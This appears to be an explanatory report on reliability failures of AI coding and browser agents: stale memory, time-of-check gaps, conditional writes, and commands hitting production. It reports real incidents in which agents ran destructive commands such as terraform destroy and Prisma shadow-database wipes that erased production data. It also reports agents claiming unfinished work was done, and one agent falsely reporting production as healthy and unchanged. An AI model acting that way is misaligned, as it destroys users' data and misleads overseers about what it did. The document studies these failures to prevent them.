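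The check has to be able to fail when the agent's belief is wrong. If `..` did lead to the wrong place on Gupta's computer, listing `..\anuraag_xyz project` from the same shell would have used the same wrong path and shown the new folder, which would have seemed to confirm the mistaken belief. Printing the folder's full path would have revealed the mistake.

A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, relied on the same principle. The user's report, *Antigravity bug*, describes an agent that said work was finished when it had not written the files or actually run the tests. Instead of relying on the agent's account, the user ran six rounds of read-only commands to find out what existed, starting with the current branch and version of the code. Telling the agent to implement one small unit at a time had reduced the confusion but not ended it.

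Nobody seems to have measured how much overhead read-backs add over a whole run. Each separate check adds a tool call and another model turn, so an agent that checks 40 changes one by one adds 40 turns. Putting the check in the same call as the write avoids most of this overhead. The agent also needs permission to read wherever it can write, which Gemini CLI apparently lacked. Some databases keep several copies that take a moment to sync, so an immediate read can return the old value and make a successful write look like a failure. Other actions can only be partly checked. For example, an agent can confirm that an email left the outbox, but not that the right person received it.

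A read-back also doesn't help if the agent ignores the result, as agents usually did with contrary evidence in the Villanova runs. For a destructive step, the shell can enforce the check instead. The earlier backup command becomes `cp -r photos /backup && diff -r photos /backup/photos && rm -r photos`. `diff` compares the two folders file by file, and the deletion runs only if `diff` finds no difference. Because the comparison reads both copies in full, it takes a moment for a small folder but can take more than an hour for a terabyte on an ordinary hard disk.

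## Information that was true when it was read

A read-back shows what a system holds when it is read, but the information may be out of date by the time an agent uses it. The agent may rely on a note it saved weeks ago during another task, or a colleague may edit a file in the few seconds the agent takes to write its next command.

### Records kept between tasks

Many agents save facts that could help with later tasks, such as which version of a program a project uses. These notes can become outdated, and so can files kept by other tools, such as the state file of Terraform, a program that manages cloud resources.

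In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for harm from outdated information in 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents. A model searched the sessions for cases that linked an earlier fact about the system, a later action that depended on it, evidence against the fact, and a visible consequence. It proposed 60 cases, of which 40 remained after a check of the cited messages and their order. These 40 involved failed tasks, corrections by the user or unsafe changes.

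The 40 chains are unconfirmed candidates. The audit relies on a model's interpretation and mostly covers one family of agents. It also doesn't show that 40% of sessions contain such a failure, since one session could contain several chains.

The main example in the paper concerns a branch, a separate line of work on a project's code. An agent's memory contains the entry `branch_is_protected = false`, but the branch is now protected, so changes must go through a pull request, which other people can review. Relying on the old entry, the agent plans a force push, which would replace the branch on the server with the agent's own version and could erase colleagues' work.

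Peng and colleagues describe a stored record as r = (k, v, τ, σ, π). The key k names the fact and v is its value, here `branch_is_protected` and `false`. The time τ covers when the agent recorded the fact and how fresh it is. The scope σ is where the fact applies, such as one branch of one repository. The provenance π is the fact's source and how much authority it has. Without τ, σ and π, an agent can't distinguish last month's rule for another branch from today's rule for this one.

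An agent may retrieve many records for a task, most of which make no difference to what it does next. Peng and colleagues call a record decision-critical if removing or changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the action the agent proposes:

P(T, I_r(S)) ≠ P(T, S)

P is the agent's planner, T is the task, S is the set of retrieved records, and I_r(S) is the same set with only record r removed or changed. If removing the branch entry would lead the agent to open a pull request, the entry is decision-critical. True records can be decision-critical too. A model's output varies between runs, so a single comparison is evidence, but not proof, that the record matters.

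A failure counts as caused by stored state if it meets three conditions:

1. The record is defective, meaning that its value is wrong now or that it doesn't apply to this task.
2. With the correct record, the agent would have proposed a different action.
3. The action it did propose leads to an incorrect or unsafe outcome.

The force push meets all three. If the agent had planned a force push regardless of what its memory contained, the entry would have been just as wrong but wouldn't have caused the failure.

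### Repairing the record before acting

Blocking the force push would leave the false entry in memory, where it could mislead the agent again the next day. StateWise, the system that Peng and colleagues built, therefore repairs the record as well. It steps in when an agent proposes an action that would change something:

1. It gathers the records connected to the action, removes or alters them one at a time, and has the agent plan again. It keeps the records that change the action and apply to the right target, for example this branch and not one with a similar name. If the action is consequential and the comparison is inconclusive, it keeps the record for checking too.
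2. It examines each record's age, source and scope, along with any conflicting evidence. If this doesn't settle whether the record is valid, StateWise runs a read-only query, such as a request for the branch's current settings. Where the answer depends on what a developer wants, it asks the developer a specific question.
3. It marks each record as valid, defective or unresolved. It corrects defective records only within the scope that the evidence supports, and keeps the old value and the evidence for reference.
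4. The agent plans again from the corrected records. In the example, it now opens a pull request.
5. A separate check compares the new action with the verified facts, the safety rules and the agent's permissions. If the check fails or a necessary record is still unresolved, the action doesn't run.

Peng and colleagues tested this on 150 coding tasks with the model GPT-5.6-sol. The right response was to act in 125 of the tasks and to stop in the other 25.

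| Condition | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

The first two rows differ in only one record, so they are good evidence that a single false entry can do a lot of damage. Deleting the entry prevented most of the unsafe actions but left the agent without information it needed.

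StateWise did better with a wrong record than the unaided agent did with a correct one, so correcting the record can't explain the whole gain. With a correct record, the unaided agent failed only on tasks that required an action, and none of its failures were unsafe. It may have declined to act too often, in which case fresh evidence from StateWise's queries could have helped it proceed.

Simply telling the agent to check for current information was much less effective than StateWise. On another set of 150 tasks with wrong records, an agent given this instruction refreshed its information in 105 runs but reached a correct outcome in only 42%, compared with 88.7% for StateWise. Peng and colleagues also ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing everything except the agent's memory between tasks. After StateWise had a chance to repair the record in the first task, agents completed 92.7% of the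 later tasks correctly, compared with 1% without a repair.

Peng and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, so these results are probably better than they would be in ordinary use. Each test introduced a defect in a single record, and simulated developers answered the questions. The researchers also gave StateWise a description of which parts of an action depend on which records and how to verify them. In a real project, somebody would have to write this description, and the agent might have to stop if it needed a fact that nobody had given it a way to check. Without the verification stage, the agent completed none of the tasks that required an action.

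### State that changes between reading and acting

Suppose an agent checks a colleague's calendar, finds 3 p.m. free and books a meeting. If somebody else takes the slot between the check and the booking, the agent creates a clash even though it read the calendar correctly. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may write to a file, somebody replaces the file with a link to a different one, and the program then opens the wrong file because it opens it by name.

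Agents leave a longer gap between reading information and acting on it than most programs do, because the model has to process each result before choosing the next action. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured an average of 1.7 seconds between dependent tool calls in a simulated Slack workspace. Combining pairs of calls into single tools, so that the second call ran without waiting for the model, cut the gap to 0.07 seconds.

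Lilienthal and Hong also examined 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work. In 56 of them, a later step assumed that something the agent had read earlier was still true. This shows how often such an error is possible, but not how often the information changes in time to cause one. Research on the problem is recent, and a July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only two papers on it.

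Browser agents can take 5–15 seconds for one step of reasoning. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine web pages they had built and five real websites (*Atomicity for Agents*, 2026). All ten failed a test in which the user wanted a ticket for no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent read it but before it clicked.

Three of the agents avoided clicking on the wrong thing when the layout changed because they identified a button by its place in the page's code rather than its position on the screen. If the button disappeared, the click failed instead of landing on an advertisement. This didn't help with the ticket, because the button to buy it hadn't changed.

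Jiang and colleagues then tried two remedies on a sample agent from OpenAI. Warning it in the prompt that pages may change had no measurable effect. They also added software that watched the page while the model was reasoning and cancelled the action if it detected a change. This prevented every failure in ten runs of each case, but left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click. Many websites change constantly for harmless reasons, so the software would also cancel some good actions. On the pages they built, the researchers scheduled the changes to happen after the agent read the page and before it acted, so the results don't show how often agents fail in ordinary browsing.

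*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar with newer models. In its clinic task, an agent had to book a suitable appointment, but the software changed a session's location after the agent had read it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 attempts without further information. When the confirmation page included a reminder to check the location and a link to the record, it succeeded in two, and it followed the link only once. When the page displayed the current location, it succeeded in 15.

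The same model did much better at approving insurance claims. The correct payment was the claimed amount minus the deductible (the part the customer pays), up to the policy's current limit. For example, if a customer claims $900 with a $100 deductible, and the limit falls from $1,000 to $600 after the agent reads it, the correct payment is $600. An agent using the old limit would approve $800. Opus 5 looked up the policy again in all ten runs without extra help and got every payment right. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one of ten runs without help, and in nine of ten when the software displayed the current policy again before approval.

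The insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions contained no similar hint. This may be why Opus 5 checked again in the insurance task but not in the clinic task. The samples are small, and the improvement for Sonnet 5 is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests in the paper.

### Updating what the agent has already read

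A harness can also correct outdated text that is still in an agent's context, which *CoAgent* (2026) calls closing the "stale-view gap".

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of a shop that offers free shipping on orders of at least $100. An agent reads this threshold in a file, and somebody then lowers it to $50. When asked about a $60 order, the agent wrongly answers that the order doesn't qualify for free shipping.

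Their software, Concord, tracks which file each piece of text in the agent's context came from. If the file changes slightly, Concord replaces the old text. If it changes a lot, Concord hides the old text and requires the agent to read the file again. Liu and colleagues compared this with weaker measures on 40 questions. For each question, the agent read a file containing an altered fact, and the researchers then restored the original fact. The table gives the number of correct answers.

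| What the agent received | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No notice | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| A notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A list of the changes, which it had to view before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The questions came from HotpotQA, a public set of general-knowledge questions, so a model might sometimes have answered correctly from its training even if the file had misled it. The true effect of the old text may therefore be larger than the first row shows. The test also favoured Concord, because every change went through a single function that Concord monitored. If people can edit the files with other programs, or the data is on a remote service, Concord needs another way to detect changes.

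### Agents' sense of elapsed time

An agent that isn't notified of changes has to judge which information to read again. People do this partly by considering how much time has passed. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models make similar judgements.

The researchers prepared 1,864 conversations in which an agent looked something up and the user later asked a question that depended on it. The topics ranged from regulations, which rarely change, to share prices, which change within seconds. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long delay before the last question. For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should look the information up again or answer from what it had. The researchers kept only the 3,016 of 5,592 versions for which the judges clearly favoured one option.

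Even on these clear cases, none of 18 models scored above 65%, although each message carried the date and time. Guessing would score 50%, because the score gives equal weight to the cases that needed another look and those that didn't. Without the timestamps, the best score was just over 55%.

Adding timestamps made most models look things up more often, whether or not people thought a lookup was necessary. Models also looked things up more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they estimated how old information was partly from the number of messages. The written reasoning of Qwen3 models mentioned a specific timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

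A general reminder to consider elapsed time made little difference. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but most other models very little. Several small open models improved greatly on new scenarios after further training on part of the dataset. *ChronoState* (2026) explores giving the model the elapsed time as a separate numerical input outside the visible prompt.

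The scores measure agreement with people, who can misjudge how quickly something changes, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. A better sense of time would also help little with changes that happen within seconds, as in the ticket example, where the agent had just looked at the price.

### Refusing writes based on old information

The system that stores the data can close this gap with a conditional write, which takes effect only if a stated condition still holds. Databases have long used conditional writes to prevent lost updates, in which one writer silently overwrites another's change. *S-Bus* (2026) describes lost updates among agents that share data.

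Suppose a shop's database stores each product's stock along with a version number that increases by one with every change. Product 4 has a stock of 10 and is at version 17. Agent A needs to record a sale of three items, and agent B a delivery of five, so the final stock should be 12. Both agents read the row, and A then sends this command:

`UPDATE products SET stock = 7, version = 18 WHERE id = 4 AND version = 17;`

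Agent B sends the same command with a stock of 15, because it also started from 10.

| Step | Ordinary writes | Conditional writes |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents read the row | Stock 10 | Stock 10, version 17 |
| A writes 7 | Stock 7 | The version matches, so stock becomes 7 and the version 18 |
| B writes 15 | Stock 15, and the sale is lost | The version is no longer 17, so the database refuses the write |
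| B reads again and adds 5 | (B has no reason to read again) | Stock 12, version 19 |

The database compares the version and changes the row in a single operation, so nothing can change in between. If the version doesn't match, the database reports zero changed rows and no error, just as it would for an order that doesn't exist. The harness has to turn this into a clear failure message, or agent B may treat the delivery as recorded.

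Git has a similar feature, the option `--force-with-lease`, which the force push in the StateWise example used. It makes the server refuse the push if the branch has moved since the local copy last recorded its position. This would stop the push from overwriting a colleague's new commits, but it wouldn't detect that someone had made the branch protected, because changing that setting doesn't move the branch.

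A version check can also be too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and then tries to publish it. If someone adds an audit note in between, the version changes from 17 to 18, although the snapshot is still fine. The version also changes to 18 if the snapshot instead fails a new validation. A version check blocks the agent in both cases, while a write that requires the validation status to still be "passed" blocks it only in the second.

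In tests on a PostgreSQL database, Zheng and colleagues made 1,600 harmless changes just before an agent's write. The version check blocked 80% of the writes that followed, while a check of the relevant conditions blocked none. Both checks blocked all the unsafe writes that the conditions covered.

Checking the conditions and then writing in a separate step was as bad as not checking at all when the researchers placed a harmful change between the two steps. When changes arrived at random times, this method led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, because the gap between the check and the write lasted only a fraction of a millisecond. Even an imperfect check is therefore useful if it comes right before the write.

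A check misses any condition its author forgot to include. The researchers tested five hazards of this kind, and the checks missed all five. In one, a job began to use a file just before an agent deleted it. The database recorded this use in a separate table, so the file's row and version didn't change. To prevent the deletion reliably, the researchers had to check that table too and make the job and the agent wait for the same lock.

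The harness should also record the version number rather than rely on the model to repeat it. In 44% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different version number from the one it had read. If it read version 17 but wrote 18, and a harmful change had just raised the version to 18, the check passed. Across three small models, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when the models supplied the version numbers, and none did when the harness recorded them.

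When a database refuses a write, the agent needs to know why. Zheng and colleagues studied refusals after which no retry would have been safe. Small models retried 48% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried 27% of the time when they were given the current data instead, and 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and its current value. The database would have blocked the retries anyway, but a clear message prevents most of them.

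Checks on database writes can't stop an agent from passing on old information without writing anything. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes an agent that read the first version of a support ticket and handed the case to another agent without changing the database, while the ticket's author was replacing that version with a second.

### Cleaning an agent's history

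Harnesses sometimes shorten or repair an agent's history, or pass it to another agent. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, found that removing past mistakes from the history can backfire if their effects are still in the system, even though the mistakes could mislead whoever continues the work.

The Salesforce researchers' first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, where agents fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right value for each slot. They stopped 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each point with four versions of the history, but the same error in the grid. The score is the share of the next few unfinished slots, often including the one with the wrong value, that held the right value at the end.

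| History | Slots correct |
|---|---:|
| Original, with the mistake visible | 50% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Original, plus a note giving the mistake and the correct value | 66% |
| Mistake rewritten as though the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

The last two histories both contained the correct value, but only the note improved the score; rewriting the history lowered it. The slot looks finished in the rewritten history, so an agent that checks its history for remaining work has no reason to return to it. This explains only part of the loss, since 2.3 of the 6.4 points lost came from the rewritten slot and 4.1 from other slots. The researchers don't know why the other slots suffered.

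The note's advantage may also come partly from appearing as a user message, since models in other studies were more likely to notice errors in a user's message than in their own. The note also contained the correct answer, which a harness often wouldn't have in ordinary use.

The second experiment used AppWorld, where agents work with simulated everyday apps such as email. The researchers stopped an agent after it had changed a database, then varied both whether the change was really there and whether the history reported success or failure. The same two models continued the work in 1,040 runs, with these rates of completing the whole task:

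| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |
| The change is there | 49% | 38% |

The models did better when the history was true, even when it recorded a failure. False reports of failure led agents to repeat work that was already done. In tasks where the original step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

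The researchers repeated the second experiment with six more models. In six of the eight models tested, the effect of a success message clearly depended on whether the change was present. Wording may explain some of this, because the failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed, while the success message was just the application's usual reply. The researchers tested individual edits, not a complete system for summarising histories.

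An agent's history sometimes records success despite an uncorrected error, even when no one has edited it. In the AgentCE-Bench runs from which the researchers took their examples, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of these cases, the grid contained a wrong value, and the agent's history included confirmation that this value had been saved.

Concord also rewrites an agent's history, but its new text matches the current files, whereas the rewritten history in the Salesforce experiment described a correction that nobody had made. A harness that shortens a history should therefore keep the record of a mistake until someone has fixed the mistake in the system. For example, if an agent has entered soup instead of curry for Tuesday's dinner, the summary should record that the plan still contains soup and needs changing, not that Tuesday's dinner is done.

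## Commands aimed at the wrong environment

An agent can have accurate, current information about one system and still send its next command to another by mistake. Many commands don't specify the system they act on. Instead, settings that the agent may never have read determine the target when the command runs.

### How a command finds its target

Suppose the developers of an online shop have a script that deletes every order, so that each round of tests starts with an empty table. They run it by typing `npm run clear-orders`, which contains no address. The script finds the database in four steps:

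1. It looks for an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives from the terminal or service that starts it. Here the name is `DATABASE_URL`.
2. If the terminal hasn't supplied the variable, a small library called dotenv reads it from a file named `.env` in the current folder.
3. The value is a connection string, which combines a user name, password, server, port number and database name. In staging it is `postgresql://app:k7Qz@db-41.example.net:5432/shop`.
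4. The script connects to that server and tells it to delete the orders.

This command does no harm in staging, but it deletes customers' orders in production, where the connection string is `postgresql://app:p2Wx@db-17.example.net:5432/shop`. The staging string differs only in the password and server number, and neither string shows which database is live.

An agent can't always tell which database a script will use by reading the `.env` file. By default, dotenv doesn't overwrite a variable that the terminal has already supplied. Suppose a developer set `DATABASE_URL` to the production address to look something up, then started the agent from the same terminal. The file shows the staging address, but the script connects to production. To find this out, the agent would have to print the value that the script receives.

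The folder an agent works in can also determine which database its commands reach. *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* (2026), from the blogging software company Wisp, describes an agent working in a temporary copy of a project. A `.env` file left there after an earlier debugging session held the production password. The agent's next database command wiped the live data, although the agent had never looked for production access. According to Wisp, without that file the command would have gone to a local database and done no damage. Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) mentions an agent that dropped 87 tables after a request about one database field. There, too, the `.env` file pointed at production.

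Other commands get their target from the login. A command to delete a database called `courses` on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, deletes the one in whichever account and region the command-line program is currently using. Some companies keep staging and production in separate accounts and use the same names in both, so only the login distinguishes them. A token can also select the account, as happened when an agent used one from an unrelated file to delete the live database of the company PocketOS. Ticong (2026) reports this case in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, based on the founder's description.

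In shell scripts, a command's target is often a variable that an earlier line set. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (2026) describes a cleanup step that reused a variable name. The variable pointed at the developer's home folder, so the cleanup deleted the folder.

Even when a command names its target, the name may not show which environment the target is in. Cloud providers generate many identifiers automatically, and these are unique but meaningless. The example server in *Destroy infrastructure*, a tutorial from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, has the ID `i-0fd4a35969bd21710`. The ID's longer form includes the region and a 12-digit account number, but the account number helps only someone who knows which account holds production.

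Host names can also fail to show which environment a database belongs to. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, bushmasterhtps (2026), a user of the hosting service Railway, gave the address of a lost production database as `interchange.proxy.rlwy.net:43835`. The database was named `railway`, after the hosting company. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, another user, azarapersi, listed an internal and a public host name for the same database. An agent that compared those two addresses might conclude that they belonged to separate databases.

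An agent can't be sure from a database's contents that it is production, either. Recent orders and real email addresses suggest that it is, but developers sometimes fill staging with a copy of last night's production data, which would include even a row that reads `environment = production`. The reliable source is usually a person or a maintained list of what each address is for, and an agent may have access to neither.

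### What Terraform creates and destroys

Terraform adds another layer between a command and its target. The user writes configuration files that describe the resources a project needs, such as servers, databases and networks. Terraform creates these resources and records their IDs in a state file, which it then uses to identify the real resources that belong to the project.

Let C be the set of resources in the configuration and S the set in the state file. Leaving aside changes to resources that are in both, the two main commands work like this:

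- `terraform apply` creates C − S, the resources in the configuration that are missing from the state file. It also removes any that are in the state file but no longer in the configuration.
- `terraform destroy` removes S, everything in the state file. As HashiCorp explains, it leaves alone any resources that the project doesn't manage.

Terraform checks the resources listed in its state file but doesn't search the cloud account for others. If the state file is missing, Terraform acts as if it has no resources, and `apply` starts to create ones that already exist. `destroy` also takes all its targets from the state file, so with a different state file, the same command deletes different resources.

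### How Grigorev lost his course platform

Both of these happened to Alexey Grigorev on the night of 26 February 2026. Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning, and he teaches Terraform. He published an account soon afterwards, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata, and added details in a later interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

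He was using Claude Code to move the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He already had a Terraform configuration for the DataTalks.Club course platform and decided to add the new site to it so that both could share a private network. The agent advised him to keep the projects separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and his Terraform state was still on the old computer's disk. He assumed it was in AWS's online storage. When the agent ran Terraform on the new laptop, he expected a plan to create five or six resources, but it listed about a hundred. He had set the agent to skip permission requests, so it was already running `apply` when he noticed. He stopped it and asked why there were so many. The agent explained, correctly, that Terraform had no record of any existing resources.

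By then Terraform had created some of the duplicates. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the new resources, leave production alone and show him the list first. The agent began deleting them with the AWS command-line program, which needs a name or ID for each resource. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on the old computer and copied the archive to the laptop. He thought the cleanup had finished, and he pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old ones.

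The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the current one. Grigorev didn't notice. While the agent was still deleting duplicates, it wrote that it couldn't continue that way and would run `terraform destroy`.

In the table, P stands for the production resources, N for the few resources the new site needed, and D for whatever Terraform created before Grigorev stopped it. The configuration C contained P and N throughout.

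| Moment | State file S | Resources in AWS | Command | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old computer | P | P | `apply` | Would have created N |
| New laptop | Empty | P | `apply` | Planned a second P as well as N, and created D |
| During the cleanup | D | P and D | `destroy` | Would have removed D |
| After unpacking the archive | P | P and the rest of D | `destroy` | Removed P |

The third row assumes that Terraform recorded the new resources in the laptop's state file before it stopped, as it normally does after an interruption. If so, `terraform destroy` would have been a good way to clean up the duplicates a few minutes earlier. After the swap, the command deleted production, which Grigorev wanted to keep, and would have left any remaining duplicates in place because the old state file didn't list them.

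The agent said that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI". But Terraform had created both the duplicates and production, so there was no reason to think that the command would affect only the duplicates. Grigorev read the agent's explanation and found it logical, and he was also picturing a state file that contained only the new resources.

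The restored state file became dangerous only when the agent changed how it deleted resources. It had been deleting them by ID, with commands that don't use the state file. It then switched to `terraform destroy`, which takes its targets from that file. The agent had unpacked the archive itself, so it had at least some evidence that the folder's contents had changed. Neither of Grigorev's accounts mentions that it checked which state file was in use.

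Before Terraform destroys anything, it normally prints every resource it is about to remove and waits for the user to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, which skips this confirmation. The list might have been hard to interpret anyway, because the duplicates and the originals came from the same configuration, so they probably had the same names in Terraform and differed mainly in their IDs. The length of the list would have been a better clue, since the interrupted run had created only part of the platform.

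Grigorev's two accounts, both from his own recollection, differ on how far he approved `terraform destroy`, but not on what it did. In the alexeyondata post, the agent announces the command and he doesn't stop it. In the Rootly interview, the agent complains that deleting things one by one is boring and suggests the command, and he agrees. Fortune's *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment by publication.

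Grigorev found out when the course website stopped loading. The database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, was gone, along with the private network, the application servers, their load balancers and the gateway used to reach the servers. He kept the platform's development and production versions in the same state file, so nothing limited the deletion to one of them.

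Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m., but the automatic backups had been deleted along with the database. AWS's event log showed that the latest one had existed, but nothing opened when he clicked on it. Around midnight he upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and an engineer replied within 40 minutes. AWS support found a copy of the backup that he couldn't see, and took about 24 hours to make it available to him. One table in the restored database contained 1,943,200 rows. Without that copy, he wrote, the older courses' data would have been lost permanently.

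He blames himself, not the agent, and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He also thinks he wouldn't have made the mistake by hand, because he would have known what `destroy` would do after he unpacked a production state file into the working folder. That is plausible, since when he did the work himself, he both moved the file and chose the next command. This time he brought the archive across believing that the deletions were over, and the agent carried on deleting.

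### A production database in a disposable role

A command can also do damage even when the user knows which database it will reach. Prisma, a tool many web developers use to manage databases, has an option that makes such damage easy to cause.

Developers change a database's structure, or schema, through migrations, which are files of commands such as "add a phone number column to the users table". Prisma's command `migrate diff` compares two schemas and lists the differences. If one of the two is given as a folder of migrations, Prisma runs them all in a spare database, called the shadow database, and uses the resulting schema for the comparison.

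The shadow database has to be empty at the start, so Prisma clears it on every run, with no confirmation prompt according to Madden, who works for Prisma. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself and deletes it afterwards. Some cloud hosts don't allow this, so their customers have to create a second database and give Prisma its address. Prisma's *About the shadow database* recommends storing the two addresses in `DATABASE_URL` and `SHADOW_DATABASE_URL`, and warns that using the same value for both might delete all the data.

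In late July 2026, an agent gave Prisma a production address as the address of its shadow database. The most detailed account, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026), draws on the developer's Reddit post. The developer was reworking pages of a personal website that compared software tools. He had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database at Supabase, a cloud host, and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the schema and content.

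The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the `--shadow-database-url`. Prisma emptied the database and began to rebuild its tables from the project's migrations folder. The folder was out of date, so Prisma didn't recreate two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, even as empty ones. The reset affected 22 tables. The site lost almost 130 tool entries, 21 comparison configurations, and its users, reviews and likes.

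A few minutes later the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. About ten minutes after the developer started using it, it told him that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. Unlike the agents in the Gemini CLI and Replit cases, it seems to have described the damage correctly.

According to Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования* ("The AI Claude deleted a developer's entire database after just 10 minutes of use"), the developer restored 96 pages with the help of another model and rebuilt 21 more that had no backup. He said that the site had almost no users and that Claude, after studying his code, had written the prompt that led to the deletion. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) gives the same cause and number of tables, but it relies on the Reddit post and two articles about it, so it adds little independent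 support.

The command shows that the agent told Prisma to treat the database as disposable. It doesn't establish the claim in Antipov's headline that the agent confused the live environment with a test one, because the agent could have given that instruction by mistake while knowing that the database was live.

Something very close to this happened at Wisp, whose account came out on 10 July and quotes the agent's transcript. The agent ran:

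`npx prisma migrate diff --from-migrations prisma/migrations --to-url "$PROD" --shadow-database-url "$PROD"`

This command passes the same address to two options. Prisma only reads the database given after `--to-url`, to compare it with the migrations, but it wipes the one given after `--shadow-database-url`. The variable is named `PROD`, so the agent almost certainly knew it was dealing with production, but it misunderstood what the second option does. Just before running the command, it wrote, "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes."

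A clearer label on the database therefore wouldn't have helped. The agent was apparently trying to be careful because this was production, and the name `diff` suggests a read-only command. Afterwards it reported that production was "completely healthy" and that it had changed nothing. The wipe may have contributed to this false report. Prisma had just rebuilt the production tables from the migrations folder, so comparing the two could easily have shown no differences.

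Wisp describes its own accident in a marketing blog, but its evidence is better than a recollection because the state of the database matches the transcript. PostgreSQL, the database program, keeps statistics about each table, and these showed new tables with no history instead of old tables with deleted rows. A separate set of tables that Prisma didn't manage had survived intact. The transcript timed the command at 14:32:39, and the oldest account in the emptied user table was created 72 seconds later, when somebody logged in and the application treated them as a new customer.

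People also make this mistake without agents. The user azarapersi reported running an almost identical command ("I ran"), which emptied the production database of a live business after 66 migrations. Another user, bushmasterhtps, lost about nine months of work records in May 2026 but didn't say whether a person or an agent had typed the command. Neither had backups, and Railway refused both requests to recover the data.

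Madden argues that such losses "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." His article promotes Prisma 8, which needs no shadow database, so the argument suits his employer, although it also blames Prisma's earlier design. The Railway cases support him, since at least one person made the same mistake with that option. But the tool doesn't fully explain the Supabase and Wisp cases, where the agent chose the option's value and Prisma's documentation contained a warning about it. The documentation also states that production doesn't need a shadow database, so an agent that had read the page would have had two reasons to stop.

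### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a December 2025 outage at Amazon, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that AWS customers used. The agent reportedly decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was unavailable for 13 hours. The cause is disputed, and the public record contains no command, transcript or list of deleted resources.

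The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them that engineer's permissions. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. A senior AWS employee called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It also said that no customer had contacted the company about the interruption, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. An AWS spokesperson confirmed the outage to Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters and said it occurred in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

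Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. It also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. After the outage, it introduced mandatory peer review for production access, among other measures.

The sides also disagree about the second outage. The Financial Times' sources linked it to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. In a statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

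The two accounts of the December outage may both be true. An agent may have chosen to delete a production environment, and a misconfigured role may have allowed the deletion. Amazon's explanation covers only the role. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. A person with the same role could have deleted it by hand, but this doesn't show that an engineer asked to fix the same problem would have done so.

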